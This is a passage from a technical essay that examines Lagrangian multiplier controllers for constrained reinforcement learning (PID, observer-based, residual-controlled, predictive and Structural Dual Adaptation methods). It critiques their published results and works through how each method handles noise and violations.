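A controller can reduce violations by keeping the average cost lower, without reacting any faster. On a hopping-robot task with TRPO, the observer cut the violation rate from 39% under PID to 1%, but it also halved the average cost, from 24.4 to 12.0, and reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081. On AntCircle with PPO, the average cost was 3.2 with the observer and 13.0 with PID, against a limit of 25. The published pseudocode keeps only increases in cost, which adds a constant penalty proportional to K_D. A high observer gain enlarges that penalty, which may be one reason for the low costs. A fair test would lower PID's limit until both controllers had the same average cost.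 The observer didn't reduce reward on every task. On a swimming task with TRPO, reward was 35.7 with the observer and 27.7 with PID, and the observer's average cost was slightly lower.

The PID baseline also had low gains, with K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. Any ω_o well above 0.1 gives the observer higher integral and derivative gains than the baseline's. The paper reports results for PID with K_D raised to 1 and the other two gains unchanged. On CarPush the violation rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the average cost didn't fall. On CarButton nearly every episode still exceeded the limit.

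To separate the moving target from the gains, the paper removed one at a time. These are the violation rates in the appendix:

| Task and algorithm | PID | PID gains, moving target | Observer, fixed limit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 79% | 65% | 54% | 33% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 45% | 41% | 32% | 29% |
| CarButton, PPO | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93% | 94% |
| CarButton, TRPO | 85% | 72% | 75% | 26% |

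By these figures, the moving target alone removes between 0 and 14 percentage points. But the main text swaps the labels of the two middle columns for RacecarGoal with PPO. With those labels, the target would account for 25 points and the observer for 14. The formula printed for the fixed-limit version also omits the observer's contributions to K_P and K_D. If the code follows the formula, that version lacks much of the observer as well as the moving target.

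The ablation figures have no spreads, and they can differ a lot from the five-seed averages. On CarButton with TRPO, the full method beats PID by 59 points in the ablation but by only 16 in the averages. The moving target probably matters, and a designer could add it to any PID controller, but these data don't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

One experiment injects noise directly, using the swimming task. The observer's violation rate was 11% without added noise, 6% at a noise level of 5 and 24% at a level of 10. Its reward fell from 35.7 to 16.2 and then 12.4. The paper concludes that the method is robust to noise and beats PID, but the observer lost about two thirds of its reward. The PID figures in that table also match the noise-free run from another table, so there is no noisy PID run to compare with.

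### Separating the penalty from the stored multiplier

A different approach is to let the penalty react quickly while the controller's memory changes slowly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, keep a stored multiplier u and calculate the penalty, which they call pressure, separately. With Δ_k as the measured violation, their basic rule is

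λ_k = max(0, u_k + K_P Δ_k)

u_{k+1} = u_k + β(λ_k − u_k), with β between 0 and 1.

The policy update uses λ_k. The difference λ_k − u_k, called the residual, changes the memory. (Liu and colleagues write ρ for K_P.) With u = 1, K_P = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the rule gives:

| Measured violation | Penalty λ | Next stored multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1.5 | 1.005 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| −20 | 0 | 0.990 |

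In the dead zone for satisfied constraints, u is already zero and the measured cost is below the limit, so both numbers stay at zero.

As long as λ is positive, the residual equals K_PΔ_k, so the stored multiplier changes by βK_PΔ_k. The rule is therefore ordinary proportional-integral feedback with K_I = βK_P. Separating the stored multiplier from the penalty makes the stored multiplier steadier, but the penalty still contains K_P times the latest measurement error.

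Liu and colleagues' results show the same thing. They compare the rule with full replacement (β = 1), the traditional augmented Lagrangian update, on small optimisation problems. On a quadratic problem with ordinary sampling noise, the stored multiplier moved 108 times less with the smaller β. The residual, the fluctuating part of the penalty, moved almost exactly as much as it did with full replacement (0.2715 compared with 0.2717).

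This controller differs from ordinary feedback near zero because its dead zone blocks only errors that make a batch look safe. A very safe batch can lower u by at most βu, while an unsafe batch can raise it by βK_PΔ_k, which has no such limit. The earlier policy, with a cost 2 below the limit and σ = 8, needs no penalty, and plain integral feedback gave it an average multiplier of about 0.12. With the same K_I, K_P = 1 and β = 0.01, this controller raises u until the average penalty equals u, which happens at 4.8 if the policy doesn't respond. If the policy does respond, its cost settles more than 5 below the limit.

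Three optional modules modify the basic rule. The first smooths the measured violation with an exponential moving average. In the example above, an average that kept 95% of its old value would remove nearly all of the unnecessary multiplier. The second divides each constraint's gain by the typical size of its recent measurements, so constraints on very different scales get comparable corrections. The third, modelled on νPI, adds a correction based on changes in the smoothed residual.

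The table shows the first two modules on the quadratic problem with heavy noise. A late iteration counts as reliable if its violation is below 0.05.

| Rule | Movement of stored multiplier | Movement of residual | Average violation | Reliable iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0.510 | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Small β | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Small β, filter | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 74% |
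| Small β, filter, scaling | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.006 | 96% |

The filter steadied the penalty but caused more violations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to lag. Another possible reason is that the filter removes most of an upward bias near zero. Worse measurements shouldn't normally make a controller safer, but such a bias would have that effect. It could explain why, on a linear problem, the unfiltered rule was reliable in 61% of late iterations with ordinary noise and 100% with heavy noise.

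Scaling helped most when the constraints had unequal scales. On the linear problem, it raised reliability from 0.6% to 81%. This fits the earlier calculation that constraints with different responses need separate gains.

For problems with a convex objective, linear constraints and exact measurements, Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges for a fixed ratio between β and the policy's step size, with both shrinking over time. For noisy batches of size B, they bound a squared error by terms that shrink during training plus a term proportional to

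K_P S/√B,

where S/√B plays the part of σ. More updates don't reduce this last term, but larger batches do. If every constraint stays far enough from the floor that noise can't switch its penalty on or off, the term improves to K_P²S²/B. A multiplier that noise often pushes to zero gets only the weaker bound.

The larger tests cover energy reserves, pricing and fair ranking rather than reinforcement learning. In the harder pricing test, all 25 runs with the small-β rule met the shortage tolerance, while none with the plain integral rule did. Full replacement also succeeded in all 25 runs but earned less profit, 48.4 compared with 49.4. The plain rule may simply have been too slow. In the ranking test, its multiplier ended at only 1.4, while those for full replacement and the residual-controlled rules ended between 14 and 32.

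### Forecasting the violation

Derivative feedback forecasts by assuming that the latest change will continue. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate the coming policy updates instead. This is model predictive control, which chemical plants and vehicles also use. At each update, the algorithm:

1. Starts from the current policy parameters.
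2. Uses the gradients of reward and cost to calculate where the next N − 1 updates would take the policy under a given sequence of multipliers.
3. Chooses the sequence that minimises the sum of (cost)² + Rλ² over those updates, where the cost is zero for safe behaviour.
4. Applies the first multiplier, updates the policy and starts again.

The forecast includes the effect of the multipliers themselves, which a difference between two past costs can't capture. A controller that accounts for this effect can ease off before the cost reaches the limit.

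The reference loop shows what a perfect model achieves. Suppose the controller knows a, b and λ* and looks one update ahead. With R = 0, it chooses the multiplier that brings the next violation to zero:

λ = λ* + 9.5 × (measured violation).

This is proportional feedback with K_P = 9.5, so it has nearly the same speed and noise as the earlier controller with K_P = 10. Even a perfect model can't help, because the forecast starts from a noisy measurement.

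The weight R limits the controller's reaction. Setting it to 0.085 lowers the gain to 1, but penalising λ itself also leaves a lasting violation. With λ* = 1, the cost settles about 0.6 above the limit.

An imperfect model adds its own errors. If the policy responds twice as strongly as the model assumes, the R = 0 controller overshoots by 95% of the violation at each update, so the cost swings above and below its limit and settles very slowly. At slightly more than twice the assumed response, the swings grow. An error in the assumed λ* leaves a lasting violation, because this controller has no running sum to correct it. Looking further ahead makes the forecast depend more on the model. If the model's estimate of the cost's drift is wrong by 0.5 per update, a forecast ten updates ahead can be wrong by 5.

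Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing λ to minimise the size of the violation solves the original constrained problem if the cost and the negative of the reward are strongly convex functions of the policy's parameters, a condition that neural network training doesn't meet. They tested the algorithm on two small control problems with known equations of motion, including balancing a pole on a cart. The algorithm enlarged the feasible region by up to 7.2% compared with PID control, at a similar average reward. Prediction is easier in these problems than in language model training, where the flag rate has no equation of motion and its gradient comes from the same noisy batch as the rate.

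### Exact responses and multiplier resets

Another way to avoid slow accumulation is to calculate the best multiplier for the current policy directly. For a policy with average cost c, the multiplier's term in the Lagrangian is λ(d − c), and the best multiplier minimizes it. That multiplier is zero if c is below d and the largest allowed value, λ_max, if c is above d. At c = d, every allowed value is equally good. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "bang-bang" response and point out that it occurs even when the cost is known exactly.

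The jump arises because the calculation treats the policy as fixed. A violation of 0.01 therefore gets the same penalty as a violation of 100. In the reference loop with λ* = 1, λ_max = 5 and exact measurements, the cost alternates between falling by about 0.4 per update under the full penalty and rising by 0.1 per update without it. If the measured outputs are eight updates old, the full penalty continues for eight updates after the cost returns to the limit, which pushes the cost 2.7 below the limit.

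Noise makes the switching irregular. For the penalty to average 1, it has to be at its maximum in 20% of updates, so only 20% of batches can have a measured cost above the limit. With σ = 2, this requires the average cost to be about 1.7 below the limit. This margin depends on σ and λ_max rather than on any decision about safety.

Multiplier resets apply half of this response. The multiplier accumulates as usual while the cost is over the limit, but drops to zero as soon as the constraint looks satisfied. This removes an outdated penalty immediately, but a policy often satisfies the constraint because of the penalty. In the noise-free reference loop with λ* = 1 and K_I = 0.01, a reset at the limit causes another violation that peaks near 1.4 and takes roughly 160 updates to correct. The next reset then starts the cycle again.

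Noise makes resets worse, because a single batch that measures below the limit by chance is enough to trigger one. When the true cost is at the limit, half of all batches measure below it, so λ would return to zero every two updates on average. The cost has to rise above the limit before λ can accumulate. With σ = 2, the average multiplier in the reference loop is only about 0.11, and the cost settles about 1.8 above the limit, compared with 2 above it with no penalty. Waiting for several safe batches in a row would make false resets rarer, but removing a needed penalty would still bring the violation back.

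In the tests by Liu and colleagues, full replacement (β = 1) acts like a milder reset, erasing the stored multiplier whenever a batch measurement falls below the limit by more than u/K_P. In their energy-reserve task, it kept shortages within the tolerance in 19% of late iterations, compared with 73% for a small β at nearly the same operating cost. Losing the stored multiplier is a plausible explanation for the difference, although β = 1 also means a much higher integral gain.

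### Structural Dual Adaptation

The simplest way to soften the exact response is to add λ²/(2β) to the expression that λ minimises. Here β is a new constant that sets how freely λ can grow. The best response becomes

λ = β × max(0, c − d), up to the cap.

This is proportional feedback with K_P = β. The jump has become a slope, and a steep slope amplifies noise in the usual way.

Yu and colleagues want the penalty to begin before the cost reaches the limit. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, takes the total reward R and total cost C of every episode in the batch and finds the λ that minimises

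τ ln(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β),

where τ is a positive constant. A search over λ finds the minimum in 15 steps without a learning rate. When the answer lies between zero and the cap, it satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d).

The new quantity m(λ) is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high value of R − λC. If high-reward episodes also have high costs, m is higher than the ordinary average and the penalty increases. A single batch therefore shows whether high reward and high cost occur together, which the PID rule ignores.

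The formula also lowers the threshold substantially. If τ is large, all episodes have nearly equal weight and m is about equal to c. The penalty then starts when the cost passes d/2 rather than d, so with a limit of 25 it starts at 12.5.

Because the rule has no running sum, the cost settles at the limit only if β has the right value. Yu and colleagues derive that value as β = λ*/m, with m evaluated at the solution, which gives 0.04 when λ* = 1 and m = 25. If λ* then rises to 2 in the reference loop while β stays at 0.04, the cost settles 1.7 above the limit. With λ* = 1 and a larger β of 1, it settles 9.6 below the limit.

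Yu and colleagues prove that λ changes by at most β times the combined change in c and m between two policies. When a batch is noisy, this bound also limits how much λ responds to sampling errors, but it limits the response to real changes equally. When τ is large, an error in the average cost enters both c and m, so λ moves by 2β times the error. When τ is small, a few episodes dominate m, and a batch of 20 can give little more information about m than a single episode.

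Their other guarantees involve a tradeoff in β. For policies stored as tables, with a bonus for randomness, the bound on the final violation is proportional to 1/β if λ_max is large enough, while the bound on lost reward is proportional to β. The convergence proof requires the product of two sensitivities to be below one: how strongly the policy responds to λ, and how strongly λ responds to the policy. The second is proportional to β, so the proof does not cover very fast reactions.

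On HASARD, a benchmark where agents act on first-person images, a version with PPO earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty. It stayed within the average cost limit in all six and had a lower average cost than the human players in four. This is good evidence that the method can train capable policies under a constraint. It is weaker evidence about noise, because a comparison with human players doesn't vary the batch size or hold the average cost equal between controllers.
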